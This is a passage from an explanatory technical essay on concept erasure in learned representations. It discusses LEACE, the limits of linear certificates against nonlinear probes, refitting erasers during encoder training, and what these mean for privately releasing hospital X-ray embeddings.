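|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird, background | 92.9% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| Mentions in tweets, dialect | 80.9% | 69.1% | 77.6% | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Toxic comments, gender or orientation mentioned | 75.9% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 67.6% |

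The second row is close to the worst case for overall erasure. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, so the edit lowered accuracy on professions by 20 points. Yet within each profession, a linear probe could still identify gender almost perfectly.

### A new population or a retrained encoder

A certificate can also fail because the mix of cases changes. In a hospital where half the patients with a tube and half of those without one have a collapsed lung, the diagnostic scores after erasure in the table above would average 0.5 without a tube and −0.27 with one. A linear probe could then detect tubes, even though the scores within each of the four cells are the same. A guarantee within each diagnosis would still hold, because it depends only on comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. Neither guarantee covers a change within the cells, such as a new scanner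 that affects patients with tubes differently.

Further training of the encoder, the network that produces the vectors, can also make an erased concept recoverable again. In the earlier two-dimensional example, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). If the encoder later learns to put gender in x₂, this fixed eraser does not remove it. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, argue that a fixed eraser then guarantees nothing. They refit their erasers every five passes through the data while training a system that compresses images or sounds for transmission.

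On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and the concept was gender, their system reached 86.3% task accuracy, compared with 60.7% for a baseline that used the same kind of encoder and fitted LEACE only at the end. However, a linear probe recovered gender with 53.8% accuracy from their system and 50.2% from the baseline. The comparison therefore supports refitting as a way to keep the vectors useful, but it does not test the claim that encoders learn to evade a fixed eraser. The loss from ordinary LEACE is also far larger than He and colleagues found on the same dataset, so much of it may be due to this particular system.

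Eid and colleagues also compare their attackers with a baseline that uses only the task label. The attackers did no better than this baseline on any of the main datasets. As the X-ray example showed, a representation can still leak the concept within task groups when this happens.

### Which family is worth certifying?

These limits have led some researchers to aim for protection against every probe, which Akbari and colleagues describe as the goal of concept erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) supports this goal with a toy example of two concept groups with two points each. After LEACE, a curved boundary still separates the groups. The paper's method maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no probe can tell the groups apart.

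Nobody has proved that a method can completely erase a concept from real representations while keeping their other useful content. Simai and colleagues describe a choice between linear erasure, which is "provable but incomplete", and nonlinear erasure, which works better in tests but lacks theoretical support. They acknowledge that when the useful content is tied to the concept, no method can keep all of that content and erase the concept completely.

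Stronger erasure can also reduce task accuracy more. In Pont and Garth's experiments, KRaM, a kernel-based method meant to remove nonlinear information, lowered task accuracy by 5 to 8 points more than LEACE did. Networks still recovered the concept with balanced accuracies of 56% to 88%.

A certificate for a restricted family has practical advantages over this. Anyone with labelled data can check the condition for affine probes by comparing averages, and the edit is often small. If a vector will only ever be used by an affine layer whose scores go into a convex loss, the linear guarantee fully covers that use. And when researchers ask whether a concept is linearly encoded, linear probes are the right family by definition.

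The opposing argument is that a certificate is useful only if its family is at least as expressive as whatever will read the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their multiclass result and advise choosing the intervention with a specific adversary in mind. More precisely, the condition at the start of this section requires the family to contain the reader's whole computation, followed by the final probe. For a language model's hidden state, that computation includes all the remaining layers, and for a released dataset it includes any model a recipient might train.

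This argument seems right for privacy. The hospital cannot make recipients use linear models, and attacking the X-ray vectors with a neural network takes little skill or money. A linear certificate for the vectors is true, but it does not address the main risk.

Even if the hospital certified the vectors against every possible reader who did not know the diagnosis, useful vectors would still reveal something about tubes to a reader who did. The hospital first has to decide whether to hide tubes overall or only beyond what the diagnosis reveals. For releases where nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within task groups, which they do not provide, or protections outside the vectors, such as access restrictions and data-use agreements.
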